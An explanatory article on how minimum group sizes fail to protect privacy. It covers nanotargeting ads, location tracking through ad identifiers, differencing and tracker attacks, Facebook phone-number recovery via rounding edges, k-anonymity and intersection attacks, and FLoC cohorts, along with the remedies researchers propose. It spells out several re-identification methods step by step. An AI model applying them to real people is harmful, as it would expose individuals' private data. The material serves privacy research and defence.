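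All nine campaigns with at least 13 skills reached only their targets. Two of the three with ten skills succeeded, as did one of the three with seven. No successful campaign cost more than $0.69.

LinkedIn's minimum audience of 300 failed because LinkedIn checked it only in the advertiser's browser. The advertising page disabled the launch button when an audience was too small, but the advertiser could switch the button back on, and LinkedIn's servers then accepted the campaign without checking the audience size. By November 2023, LinkedIn was holding such campaigns under the status "audience too small" until the advertiser enlarged the audience. An advertiser can still reach a chosen member, but only as part of an audience of at least 300.

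Merino and colleagues estimate that at least a quarter of a billion members had been exposed. About 28% of the profiles in their sample listed 26 or more skills, enough for a 95% chance of being unique, and they applied that share to all 970 million members. The estimate is rough because the sample was not random and about half of it came from the United States.

### Following a phone with purchased advertisements

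Vines, working with Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington, used advertisements to find out where someone was, whereas the LinkedIn and Facebook experiments delivered messages to people whose location did not matter. They bought the advertisements through a company they did not name, which places advertisements in many phone apps. The company required a $1,000 deposit and let them aim an advertisement at one phone by its advertising identifier. It evidently had no minimum group size for such campaigns.

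Researchers created a grid of advertisements covering a city, all aimed at the same phone but each tied to a different spot. When the phone's owner opened an app that carried advertisements, the advertising company delivered the one for the nearest spot and reported this to the researchers within about seven minutes, even if the owner didn't click on it. In their accuracy tests, every delivered advertisement was for a spot within eight metres of the phone.

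The researchers tested this for a week with ten phones set up for the study, carried on a commute by foot and bus. They used the advertisements to identify the home and office within the first day. They detected visits to a coffee shop and a bus stop only some of the time, because a phone that had just come from another targeted spot had to stay there for about four minutes to be detected. When they chose five buildings in advance, they could detect a visit to one within ten minutes. The company's reports also named the app in which each advertisement appeared, which showed that a phone's owner used Grindr, a gay dating app.

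The researchers needed the advertising identifier beforehand, and they took it from the phones' network traffic. After a reset, advertisements aimed at the old identifier kept arriving for up to five hours. The company never contacted the researchers about their unusual activity, which lasted three months.

Vines also surveyed 20 other companies that sell targeted advertising. Of those that accepted email addresses or similar identifiers, Facebook required at least 20, Google required 1,000, and one company relied on a service that required 100,000. Six others listed no minimum. The survey dates from 2016 and 2017, so it does not describe the current market. The Trade Desk now requires more than 1,500 active IDs in each ad group, which should prevent an advertiser there from aiming one at a single phone.

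### Proposed remedies

González-Cabañas and colleagues want Facebook to refuse any campaign whose audience, after all filters, contains fewer than 1,000 active users, and they consider 100 the lowest acceptable minimum. This rule would have stopped their own campaigns, and the same rule on Twitter would have stopped the one aimed at Ronaldo. It would not stop an advertiser who added the target to a list of 999 active users with ad blockers, because only the target would see the ad. Padding an audience defined by attributes requires accounts that match every attribute. That is probably easier on LinkedIn, where members list their own skills, than on Facebook, which infers interests from behaviour.

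They also suggest allowing fewer than nine interests in an audience, down from 25. An advertising company told them that fewer than 1% of campaigns use more than nine, so few advertisers would notice. But the limit would protect people only from a sender who knows a random selection of their interests. In the researchers' model, a sender who knows a user's four rarest interests can single that user out about 90% of the time. Advertisers could also still add a town, an employer or a college.

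Korolova proposed that Facebook match advertisements only to information that users have made public. An advertiser who learned that someone matched would then learn only what was already on their public profile. This would protect private information but would not stop advertisers from reaching a chosen person, since the LinkedIn campaigns used only public information. Korolova also pointed out that the change would give Facebook a commercial reason to push users to make more information public.

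Faizullabhoy and Korolova propose telling users which advertiser placed an ad, every criterion used to select its audience, and roughly how many people are seeing it. An advertiser could still reach a single person, but the disclosure would correct that person's assumption that many others are seeing the same ad.

The University of Washington's *ADINT*, a summary of the phone study, recommends preventing location tracking by requiring a minimum number of locations, as well as people, for each advertisement. It also recommends vetting buyers more carefully and not reporting which app showed an advertisement or exactly when. Vines doubts that the industry will do enough voluntarily. Restrictions inconvenience legitimate advertisers, who can take their business to a less restrictive company, so government regulation may be necessary.

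No replication of the Facebook or LinkedIn experiments seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. LinkedIn's fix prevents anyone from repeating the original experiment there. The public evidence that an advertiser could reach one person on Facebook by combining interests dates from late 2020, and it is unclear whether Facebook has since started to enforce a minimum size for such audiences.

Newer work assumes that platforms enforce the minimum. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) considers an attacker whose campaigns all meet the platform's minimum audience size, and who tries to infer a sensitive attribute from how a user responds over a series of campaigns. It treats the minimum, budget limits, and rules on which attributes an advertiser may combine as constraints that affect the cost and accuracy of the attack.

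## Subtracting one permitted group from another

A minimum group size does not limit how small the difference between two permitted groups can be. If two groups are identical except that one includes an extra person, anyone who sees both totals can learn something about that person by subtracting one total from the other, which is called differencing.

At the hypothetical employer with ten staff and a minimum group size of five, two permitted questions are enough to expose one person. Beth is the only person in the Leeds office in her thirties. The manager asks how many of the ten staff use the debt-advice service, and the system answers seven. The manager then asks about everyone except Leeds staff in their thirties, a group of nine, and the system answers six. Only Beth was left out of the second group, so she must use the service. Before asking these questions, the manager could only estimate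 a 40% chance that she did.

Subtraction also works on sums. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, a 1983 survey by Denning and Schlorer, gives the example of an electrical engineering department with one female professor. Anyone who knows the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can work out hers.

An obvious response is to refuse questions about nearly everyone as well as questions about very few people. If a database has n people and the minimum group size is k, a group larger than n − k leaves out fewer than k people, and subtracting the group's total from the overall total reveals the total for those left out. The stricter rule allows only questions about groups of between k and n − k people. It would have blocked the manager's question about nine of the ten staff.

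Adding an upper limit on group size doesn't prevent subtraction for long, because both groups can fall within the limits. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), use an invented college with 12 members, where the minimum group size is two and the system answers only for groups of two to ten. An observer knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

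Jan Schlorer had already used this method on counts. The group of four is called an individual tracker because it helps the observer track down facts about one person. To build it, the observer must split a description of the target into two parts, here "woman" and "computer science professor". Each new target requires a new tracker.

### One tracker for everyone

Denning and colleagues found a way to avoid starting again. The observer chooses any group T that contains between 2k and n − 2k people. For any group C that is too small to ask about directly,

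count(C) = count(C or T) + count(C or not T) − n

where "C or T" means everyone who is in at least one of the two groups.

Everyone is either in T or not in T, so the two counts on the right include each person outside C once and each person in C twice. They add up to n + count(C), and subtracting n leaves count(C).

The system will answer both questions. "C or T" contains at least 2k people because T does, and fewer than n − k because T has at most n − 2k people and C adds fewer than k. The same is true of "C or not T", since the people outside T also number between 2k and n − 2k. An observer who doesn't know n can find it by adding count(T) and count(not T).

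Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and its database only answers queries about groups of 50 to 950 people. T can be any group of 100 to 900 people, and the observer chooses the 400 who work in sales. C is a description that fits one person, who works in sales.

| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 400 | £16,000,000 |
| Not sales | 600 | £27,000,000 |
| Target or sales | 400 | £16,000,000 |
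| Target or not sales | 601 | £27,052,000 |

The first two rows add up to 1,000 people and £43,000,000, and the last two to 1,001 people and £43,052,000. The description therefore fits exactly one person, who earns £52,000. Every answer covered at least 400 people, eight times the minimum.

The observer can use the same method to answer a yes-or-no question. When C is "the target, and on sick leave", the last two counts add up to 1,001 if the target is on leave and 1,000 otherwise. The sales department also works as a tracker for every other employee, and learning each new fact about someone takes only two more questions.

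### Why a larger minimum does not help

A general tracker, which works for everyone, can exist only if k is at most a quarter of n. The company could therefore rule it out by raising its minimum to 251, but its database would then refuse every group of 250 or fewer and every group of 750 or more, about half of all possible sizes. The refused groups would include most of the departments and age bands that anyone would want to study.

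Even this would not be enough, because Denning and colleagues show that two overlapping groups can replace a single tracker as long as k is no more than a third of n. They add that individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to half of n. At that point the database answers almost no queries, so a minimum high enough to protect individuals would make it useless.

Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues prove that a database with at least 4k people, where k is the minimum group size, must have a general tracker if its records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds. For a minimum of 50, that is 101 kinds. Real records vary far more than that. Schlorer found that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records in one medical database. Schlorer also calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the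 possible groups are trackers, so an observer could find one by guessing. Nobody had made a definitive study of real databases, but an observer who knows only that a company employs a fair number of both men and women has a good candidate for a tracker.

Banning "or" and "not" from questions does not look promising either, because an observer can often work out the forbidden counts by adding and subtracting permitted ones. For example, the number of people not in sales is the total number of people minus the number in sales.

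The method requires exact answers and records that stay the same between questions. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot both give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and keep every individual's data completely secret. Adding noise makes the answers inexact, and differential privacy is a way of deciding how much noise to add.

### Included and excluded audiences

Advertising platforms let advertisers subtract one group from another as an ordinary feature. A magazine that wants to advertise subscriptions to the people on its mailing list who don't already have one can include the mailing list and exclude the list of subscribers. On Facebook, someone on both lists would not see the advertisement.

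Differencing can be used to reach people as well as to learn about them. An advertiser can target a list and exclude a copy of it with one name removed, which leaves an audience of one. Whether the platform delivers the advertisement depends on whether it applies its minimum size to the remaining audience or only to the lists.

Facebook also required advertisers who targeted an address to include everyone within at least a mile of it. In 2018, Faizullabhoy and Korolova found that they could include one such circle and exclude others that overlapped it, leaving only the area around a chosen house. They tested this in their own neighbourhood, and Facebook delivered the advertisements even when the remaining area was only hundreds of feet wide.

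Facebook still required more than 20 users to match the campaign. Few households have that many, so the circles alone would rarely single out one family. They work better for buildings with many visitors. The researchers' main concern was that someone could target ads at people who visit a Planned Parenthood clinic, a rehab centre or a cancer treatment centre. The one-mile minimum failed because Facebook applied it to each circle separately, whereas it applied the 20-person minimum to the users left after the subtraction.

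When the researchers reported this, Facebook asked how it compromised users' data. The researchers answered that Facebook's campaign reports would show the advertiser how many people in the building had seen the advertisement, along with their age groups, genders and types of device. Facebook closed the report without responding to that point.

### A phone number from rounded counts

Facebook rounded the audience sizes it showed to advertisers, usually to the nearest ten for small audiences. This made differencing harder, because adding or removing one person would usually leave the rounded figure unchanged. Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues showed how to get around the rounding in *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting* (2018).

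Their method depends on finding a rounding edge. If a platform rounds to the nearest ten, it shows an audience of 84 as 80 and an audience of 85 as 90. An advertiser with an audience of 84 can add one more person and see whether the figure rises to 90. The researchers couldn't see the exact size, so they found the edge by adding names from public voter records one at a time until the figure changed. Facebook's rounding was consistent, so the same audience gave the same figure each time.

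They first used this to find out who had visited a website. Facebook gives website owners tracking code that adds visitors to an audience. Facebook would not deliver advertisements to fewer than 20 people, but it let advertisers include or exclude much smaller audiences, even one person. The researchers combined their site's visitors with enough other people to put the total just above a rounding threshold, then excluded the target. If the rounded total fell, the target had visited. They tested this on 40 volunteers, half of whom had visited the site. The method was right about all 20 who had not visited and 18 of the 20 who had. The other two had browser extensions that blocked the tracking code.

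A second attack used Facebook's removal of duplicates to recover a person's phone number from their email address. When the researchers uploaded both the email addresses and phone numbers of 50 friends and relatives, Facebook reported an audience of 50, because it recognised which address and number belonged to the same person. An attacker could therefore use the reported size to check whether an address and a number belonged together.

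Finding a seven-digit phone number by testing one number at a time would take up to ten million attempts. The researchers instead tested one digit at a time. They uploaded a list of every number that began with 0, another of every number that began with 1, and so on for each digit in each position. With seven positions and ten possible digits, this required only 70 lists of a million numbers each.

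They then compared each of these lists with one that contained the target's email address, using a Facebook page that showed how much two audiences overlapped. The page accepted only audiences of at least 1,000, so the researchers padded both lists with the same strangers. It also rounded the overlap to the nearest 5% of the smaller audience, or 100 people for an audience of 2,000. In the simplest version, the two lists have 1,949 strangers in common, which Facebook reports as 1,900. If the first list contains the target's phone number, Facebook matches the target on both lists, and the overlap rises to 1,950, which Facebook reports as 2,000.

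The researchers recovered the phone numbers of 11 out of 14 volunteers in Boston and all eight in France. Of the three volunteers whose numbers they couldn't recover, one had never given Facebook a number, and the other two had given more than one, so several digits seemed to fit the same position. Uploading the French lists took a week, but the researchers could reuse them for anyone in France, and recovering each number then took less than 20 minutes. They never placed an advertisement or paid Facebook anything, and the targets had no way of noticing.

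A third attack combined the first two. Without starting from anyone's email address, the researchers recovered the phone numbers of nine out of ten volunteers who had visited a test page and had a number on Facebook. A larger minimum group size would have made little difference to any of these attacks, since an advertiser can always add more strangers to the group.

### Facebook's fixes

Venkatadri and colleagues proposed that Facebook stop removing duplicates across different kinds of identifier, so that someone who appeared on a list once by email address and once by phone number would count as two people. They proved that the reported size would then reveal nothing about whether the address and the number belonged together. However, Facebook would overstate the size of some audiences.

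Facebook chose a stricter version and stopped showing sizes for any list that mixed kinds of identifier, or any combination of lists with different kinds. In his talk *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising*, Steve Weis, a former Facebook employee who was involved in the episode, explains why the company did not want to count people twice. Advertisers care a great deal about accurate figures, Facebook had already been in trouble for accidentally overestimating video audiences, and it might have been sued. It also would not remove the estimates altogether, because advertisers need a rough idea of how many people they are paying to reach. Weis describes the fix as a way to buy time, and recalls that even this small change led hundreds of customers to ask why their estimates had stopped working.

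The fix stopped advertisers from linking an email address to a phone number, but they could still look for the points where a rounded audience estimate changed. By early 2018 Facebook was also adding noise to its estimates. *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, by Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues, describes how the same research group removed the noise by averaging the estimates for versions of one list that contained different fake entries.

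In March 2018 the group reported another leak, which needed only one kind of identifier. According to MarTech, an advertiser could add someone's email address to a list at a rounding edge and then select an attribute, such as "female". If the estimate changed, the person had that attribute. The advertiser could repeat this for about 1,200 attributes, roughly half of them from outside data brokers, and build a profile of the person for free.

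This flaw led Facebook to suspend reach estimates for uploaded lists. When it restored them more than a year later, AdExchanger reported that Facebook had made its rounding more complex, improved its detection of misuse, and limited the number of audiences and automated requests per account.

Weis gives reasons to doubt the last two, but discussed them only as options for a company in Facebook's position and declined to confirm which measures Facebook had adopted. Detecting unusual behaviour is difficult because legitimate advertisers also upload strange lists and use them in unexpected ways. An attacker can make the lists look more ordinary or divide the work among many accounts. A limit on requests has to be high enough for legitimate advertisers, who create many audiences, and an attacker can get around it by using more accounts. A company could reserve the feature for advertisers who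 have spent a lot of money, but it is especially popular with small businesses that spend little.

These measures probably do more against the phone number attack than against the attribute leak. Finding a phone number takes dozens of very large uploads and a comparison for each digit, so a limit at least slows the attack down. An attribute leak reveals a single yes or no, and Weis acknowledges that slowing advertisers down or giving them uncertain answers could prevent it only by making the estimates much less useful. Facebook eventually had to decide which attributes were too sensitive to support. Weis considers an interest in cancer therapies sensitive but an interest in cancer charities not, and notes that an attribute that is harmless in the United States might get a person killed elsewhere.

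### OpenAI's check after exclusions

OpenAI exempts exclusion lists from its minimum of 25,000 matched users. This is safe only because it also applies the minimum to the people left after exclusions.

| Included list | Excluded list, all of whom are on the included list | People left | If OpenAI checked only the included list | Under OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
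| 28,000 | 5,000 | 23,000 | Allowed | Refused |
| 25,000 | 24,999 | 1 | Allowed | Refused |

The 28,000 row shows how the rule restricts a legitimate advertiser. A shop that wants to leave out 5,000 recent customers has to start with a list of at least 30,000.

The risk of subtraction existed before the exemption. An advertiser could have included 25,001 people and excluded 25,000 of them, leaving one person, and both lists would have met the minimum.

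Counting the audience after exclusions protects people from being singled out for an advertisement. It doesn't necessarily protect information about them, because an audience of 30,000 and the same audience without one person would both meet the minimum. Whether anyone could learn something by comparing the two depends on what OpenAI reports about each. OpenAI doesn't show advertisers which users matched, and it gives audience sizes as ranges. According to PPC Land, it made these ranges finer in the same update that exempted small exclusion lists. With finer ranges, removing one person is more likely to change the reported range. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how it calculates the ranges, so the public can't tell whether it has avoided Facebook's mistake.

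OpenAI does not say whether it recounts the audience after a postcode filter is applied. This matters because limiting a campaign to one postcode has the same effect as excluding everyone who lives elsewhere. If 25,000 customers were spread evenly over 5,000 postcodes, a campaign limited to one of them would have five people left.

OpenAI also does not explain whether it recounts the remaining audience when an advertiser edits a list. An exclusion list could grow after a campaign starts, leaving fewer people than on the first day.

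### Auditing the questions

Counting the residual audience works when an advertiser subtracts one group from another within a single campaign. When someone asks two separate questions and subtracts the answers outside the system, the system has to check the second question against a record of the first. The stricter rule that Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe requires this check, which is called query auditing.

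A simple version refuses any group that shares more than a few people with an earlier one. Denning and Schlorer saw no practical use for it. Once a database had released the total salary of all staff, it would have to refuse the totals for men and for women.

Refusing only when two groups differ by a single extra person would be less restrictive, but it misses some combinations. Suppose Amir and Beth together earn £70,000, Beth and Carl earn £80,000, and Amir and Carl earn £90,000. The rule would allow all three totals, because no pair can be made by adding one person to another pair. But adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second gives £80,000, which is twice Amir's salary.

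Denning and Schlorer describe the audit expert, an algorithm by Chin and Ozsoyoglu that detects such cases for sums. It keeps a table with a column for each person and a row for each question, with a 1 for everyone the question covers and a 0 for everyone else. By adding and subtracting rows, the algorithm checks whether a new answer would let someone derive one person's value, in which case the system can refuse to answer.

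The time this takes grows with the square of the number of people. A computer can easily handle the million or so steps per question needed for 1,000 people, but a platform with a billion users would need about a billion billion. Weis adds that advertising platforms are harder to protect than the fixed databases used in most research, because their data changes constantly and attackers supply some of it. Some methods that might help would require a platform to store a lot of history.

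The audit expert also has gaps. It protects only exact values, so it would allow answers that narrow a salary down to within £100. It would allow a total for two people, even though either of them could subtract their own salary and learn the other's. Each answer also restricts later ones, so an early question that nobody much needed can force the system to refuse an important one. Choosing the largest set of answers that is safe to release is an NP-complete problem, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

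Collusion is harder to deal with. A system that keeps one record of everyone's questions can catch users who pool their answers, but it then has to refuse some users' questions because of what others have asked. A malicious user could ask questions just to block other users. An advertising platform that lets almost anyone open an account can't reliably tell whether two advertisers are working together.

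Refusals can leak information. Suppose the highest salary in a team of six is £60,000, and someone then asks for the highest salary among the five members other than Carl. If the answer is also £60,000, the system can safely give it, because any of the five could be the top earner. If the answer is lower, giving it would reveal that Carl earns £60,000, so the system refuses. But anyone who understands this rule can infer Carl's salary from the refusal.

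In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to refuse a new question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the new question's true answer. The user could have predicted the refusal from the same information, so the refusal reveals nothing. However, the system refuses more often. It would have to refuse the question about the five team members every time, even when the answer would have been harmless. The audit expert's refusals are already safe in this sense, because its table records who each question covers but not what they earn.

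Refusals in Facebook's old Audience Insights dashboard revealed information about individuals, except under the few filters that hid every small audience. Refusals can also do this when a platform enforces a minimum audience size. If a platform accepts 1,000 matched users and refuses 999, the cutoff works like a rounding threshold, and a refusal can reveal whether one particular entry on the advertiser's list matched an account. Facebook told Venkatadri and colleagues that it considered this kind of leak "extremely low risk". The risk is greater if the platform counts users after applying every filter, as it must to prevent nanotargeting, because a refusal could then reveal whether someone matched a sensitive filter. A platform could avoid this by basing refusals only on what the advertiser already knows, such as the number of entries on the list, but an advertiser can pad the list with invented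 addresses.

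## k-anonymity and what repeated releases reveal

The operator of a database can block queries that would single out one person. An organisation that publishes a whole file can't control how readers sort and filter it, so it has to build the minimum group size into the file before release. The usual method is k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998.

A file is k-anonymous if, for every record, at least k − 1 other records have the same values for all the quasi-identifiers. The condition does not apply to the sensitive column, such as a diagnosis, which publishers usually leave exact because researchers need it.

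### Generalisation and suppression

Publishers have two main ways to make a file k-anonymous. Generalisation replaces a value with a broader one, such as an age band instead of an exact age, or a country instead of a city. Suppression deletes a value or a whole record.

| Original postcode | Original age | Published postcode | Published age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13012 | 28 | 13010–13019 | 20–29 | HIV |
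| 13015 | 24 | 13010–13019 | 20–29 | Heart disease |
| 13018 | 21 | 13010–13019 | 20–29 | Flu |
| 13011 | 34 | 13010–13019 | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 13014 | 37 | 13010–13019 | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 13019 | 31 | 13010–13019 | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 13013 | 83 | Suppressed | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Each published record belongs to a group of three, although every original record was unique. The hospital suppressed the 83-year-old's record because no other patient was close in age. Keeping it would have required an age band from the thirties to the eighties.

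### ℓ-diversity and t-closeness

Everyone in the group in their thirties has cancer, so anyone who knows that a 34-year-old neighbour is in the file learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The York office, where all five staff used the debt-advice service, has the same problem.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity to prevent this. It requires the sensitive values in each group to be sufficiently varied. One version measures variety by entropy. If p(s) is the share of a group with the sensitive value s, the group must satisfy

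−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ

The three patients in their twenties have three different diagnoses, so their entropy is log 3 and they meet the condition for ℓ = 3. The patients in their thirties all have cancer, so their entropy is zero. The hospital could fix this by merging the two groups into one aged 20 to 39. Half of the merged group have cancer and the other three diagnoses occur once each, so its entropy is about log 3.5.

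The ℓ-diversity condition doesn't account for how common each value is in the whole file. A group in which half the patients have HIV and half have flu meets the condition for ℓ = 2. But if only 1% of patients in the file have HIV, anyone who learns that a person is in that group raises their estimate of that person's chance of having HIV from 1% to 50%. A group can also meet the condition with values that reveal much the same thing, such as three types of cancer.

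A stricter condition called t-closeness deals with the HIV example by requiring the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole file. If the publisher measures distance by the largest difference in any value's share, the HIV group is at least 0.49 from the whole file and would fail at t = 0.1.

Enforcing t-closeness removes the patterns researchers look for. At t = 0, every group would have the same mix of diagnoses, so the file could not show that an illness was more common at some ages or in some places. It also makes the groups very large. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith anonymised a census file with k = 10 and got groups averaging 45 people. Adding ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5 raised the average to about 450, and t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to nearly 1,300.

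### Two hospitals and one patient

All three conditions apply to one file at a time. Suppose the 28-year-old with HIV also visits a second hospital, which publishes its own file with k = 4. The first hospital has merged its two groups to satisfy ℓ-diversity.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Published postcode | 13010–13019 | 13010–13019 |
| Published age | 20–39 | Under 35 |
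| Records in the group | 6 | 4 |
| Diagnoses | Cancer (three patients), flu, heart disease, HIV | Asthma, diabetes, HIV, tuberculosis |

The patient's employer knows their age and postcode, and that they visited both hospitals about the same illness. The employer would put the chance of HIV at one in six from the first file alone, and at one in four from the second alone. Both groups satisfy ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 3, but HIV is the only diagnosis that appears in both, so the two files together reveal it with certainty.

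This is a smaller version of an example by Ganta and colleagues, who call the method an intersection attack. The attack works because the files give exact diagnoses and the employer can tell which group the patient is in. Neither hospital could have found the problem by checking only its own file. Each would have had to know what the other was publishing, and a patient may also appear in files from insurers, pharmacies and researchers.

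Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of US census records, treating occupation as the sensitive value. Adult had 30,162 people and 14 occupations, and IPUMS had 70,187 people and 247 occupations. The researchers drew two samples from each set, with 5,000 people in both, anonymised the samples separately with k = 5, and compared the groups that each of those 5,000 people fell into.

| Result for the 5,000 people in both samples | Adult | IPUMS |
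|---|---|---|
| Exact occupation revealed | About 12% | About 60% |
| Occupation narrowed to four possibilities or fewer | More than 60% | About 95% |

The researchers assumed that the attacker could always find the right group. This assumption is realistic for methods that publish clear age bands and postcodes, but some methods publish group averages instead. With those methods, an attacker who chose the group with the closest average was right about 70% of the time.

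A larger k reduced the number of people exposed. At k = 5, however, the IPUMS groups already averaged nearly 40 people, and the attack still revealed most people's occupations. Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in k-anonymity, since its designers had a single release in mind. They recommend methods that add randomness, such as differential privacy, whose guarantees weaken but still hold when someone combines several releases.

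### Re-identifying students in the EdX file

A publisher can create the same problem within one file by applying the minimum separately to several sets of attributes. Harvard and MIT did this when they published the records of 476,532 students from EdX, their online learning platform. To comply with US student privacy law, they chose k = 5 and applied it to 17 sets of attributes. Sixteen sets each covered one course and consisted of a student's gender, birth year and country, whether they had enrolled, and how many forum posts they had written. The last set was the list of courses the student had enrolled in.

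*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) found that 7.1% of the students were unique when all these attributes were combined. Some were unique only because they had left out details such as their age, so an outsider who knew those details couldn't be sure of a match. Allowing for this, 9,125 students (1.9%) were still unambiguously unique.

Harvard and MIT had never promised to protect the full combination of attributes, but they had meant to protect the list of courses, and 245 students were unique by that list alone. Cohen suspects that they made the file 5-anonymous for course lists first, then deleted records to protect the other sets of attributes, and that these deletions shrank groups they had already checked.

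Cohen then tried to identify students by name. People often list their course certificates on LinkedIn, so an employer could use a job applicant's certificates to find their EdX record and see which courses they had failed to complete. Cohen searched for 135 students and identified three, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course. The search required a one-month LinkedIn subscription costing $119.95. An ethics board had ruled out contacting the students, so Cohen could not confirm the matches, but was 90% to 95% confident in them.

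Three out of 135 is a low success rate, but the search covered only some of the students at risk. Among the 16,224 students with a certificate, Cohen counted 333 who had failed to complete a course and whom an employer could single out using the details on a typical CV.

### Undoing generalisation

Cohen's other attacks need no outside information. They work because a well-designed algorithm keeps the data useful by generalising it no more than necessary.

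Suppose a file records whether each of four people is old and whether each is rich, and the publisher wants k = 2. Two people are neither old nor rich, so their records already match. The other two are old, and the publisher has hidden whether they are rich. If both or neither were rich, their records would have matched and the publisher would have had no reason to hide anything, so exactly one of them must be rich. An outsider can't tell which one, but each of the two can work out whether the other is rich.

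Cohen calls this kind of attack downcoding. For some kinds of data, it works against every algorithm that generalises along a fixed hierarchy, such as city to country to continent, and generalises no more than necessary. When the data are clustered in a fairly natural way, an attacker can recover hidden detail in at least three-eighths of the attributes for a constant fraction of the records. With more contrived data, the attacker can nearly always recover everything.

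Downcoding works even if the publisher treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier. k-anonymity can therefore fail even when publishers correctly judge what outsiders know, contrary to a common defence of it. The attack also works against ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, which add nothing to k-anonymity when there is no separate sensitive column. But Cohen did not test it on real anonymisation software, and knew of no package that guarantees it generalises as little as possible. The proof shows that k-anonymity's protection depends on the data, and a publisher may have no easy way to tell whether a given file is vulnerable.

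### Singling out under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, and it names singling out as one way to identify a person. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) turns singling out into a mathematical test.

They couldn't simply define singling out as finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data, because anyone can do that by luck. In a random group of 365 people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person with a probability of

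365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%

They therefore count it as an attack only if the description is too specific to succeed by luck nearly as often. "A vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March" would almost never fit anyone in a group of 365. If someone who had seen the published data could often produce a description this specific that fitted exactly one person, the data must have helped.

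A k-anonymous file can provide most of such a description. If it has many columns, the published values for a group may fit the k people in that group and almost nobody else in the world. The attacker then adds an unrelated condition that about one person in k meets, such as having a birthday in the first 73 days of the year for a group of five. The chance that exactly one member of the group meets it is (1 − 1/k)^(k−1). This is 41% when k is five and falls only to about 37% as k grows, so a larger minimum group size makes little difference.

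The attacker does not learn whether the description worked. In a later paper, Cohen uses downcoding to single out many people at once with near certainty, but only under the narrower conditions in which downcoding works.

Cohen and Nissim also proved that differential privacy prevents singling out in their sense. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the EDPB, had concluded nearly the opposite, saying that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out and that differential privacy might not. Cohen and Nissim argue that regulators should reconsider this, but they describe their test as covering only part of what the law means by anonymous. Releases that each pass the test may also fail it when combined. Publishing one exact count is safe under their definition, but publishing many from the same data may not be.

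### The case for k-anonymity

Publishers still use k-anonymity partly because it is easy to understand and check. Anyone with the finished file can count the records in each group. Cohen found the 245 exposed EdX students this way, and Harvard and MIT could have done the same before publishing. Each row also still corresponds to a real person, and Cohen acknowledges that this appeals to people who use the data. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer see k-anonymity and differential privacy as complementary, because each has its own strengths and a publisher can use one to improve the other.

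k-anonymity also protects against casual lookup. Someone who searches a file for a neighbour by age and postcode will find at least k records, and may well give up. The law often asks for little more than this. The GDPR considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and US student privacy law assumes an attacker without personal knowledge of the circumstances.

According to Cohen, defenders also argue that the files researchers have broken were badly prepared and that re-identifying people takes rare expertise. The EdX file is evidence against both claims. Harvard professors with expertise in privacy and statistics oversaw its preparation, and Cohen identified students by searching LinkedIn by hand.

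The argument about casual lookup is stronger, but it depends on how much a casual observer knows. An acquaintance might easily know a student's gender, age and country and which EdX courses they had taken. Those details alone were enough to single out about 7,100 students.

### Browser cohorts

Google tried to use k-anonymity to replace third-party cookies, which let an advertising company recognise the same browser on every site where the company has code. Its proposal, FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts), put each browser in a cohort with thousands of others that had visited similar sites. Advertisers would see the cohort's ID instead of one for the individual browser.

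*Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) describes the version that Google tested in 2021. The browser listed the sites its user had visited in the past seven days and converted the list into a short code, using a method that tends to give similar lists the same code. A central server then sorted the codes into 33,872 cohorts of at least 2,000 browsers each.

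Each cohort was large enough to conceal an individual browser, but a browser's cohort could change as its user's habits changed. Berke and Calacci use an example with six devices and a minimum cohort size of three to show how a sequence of cohorts could identify a device.

| Device | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cohort 1 | Cohort 1 | Cohort 1 |
| 2 | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 2 |
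| 3 | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 1 |
| 4 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 1 | Cohort 1 |
| 5 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 |
| 6 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 2 |

Every cohort has three members in every period, but after two periods devices 1 and 6 each have a unique sequence of cohorts, and after three periods all six devices do. A tracking company could record these sequences on each site and match them to follow devices across sites, as it could with a third-party cookie.

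Berke and Calacci estimated how quickly a browser's sequence of cohorts would become unique by running Google's method on a year of browsing records from more than 90,000 US devices. They split the records into 305,312 four-week samples and assumed that browsers would change cohorts weekly, since Google had not specified how often. With a minimum cohort size of 2,000, more than half of the samples had a unique sequence after three weeks, and 95% did after four.

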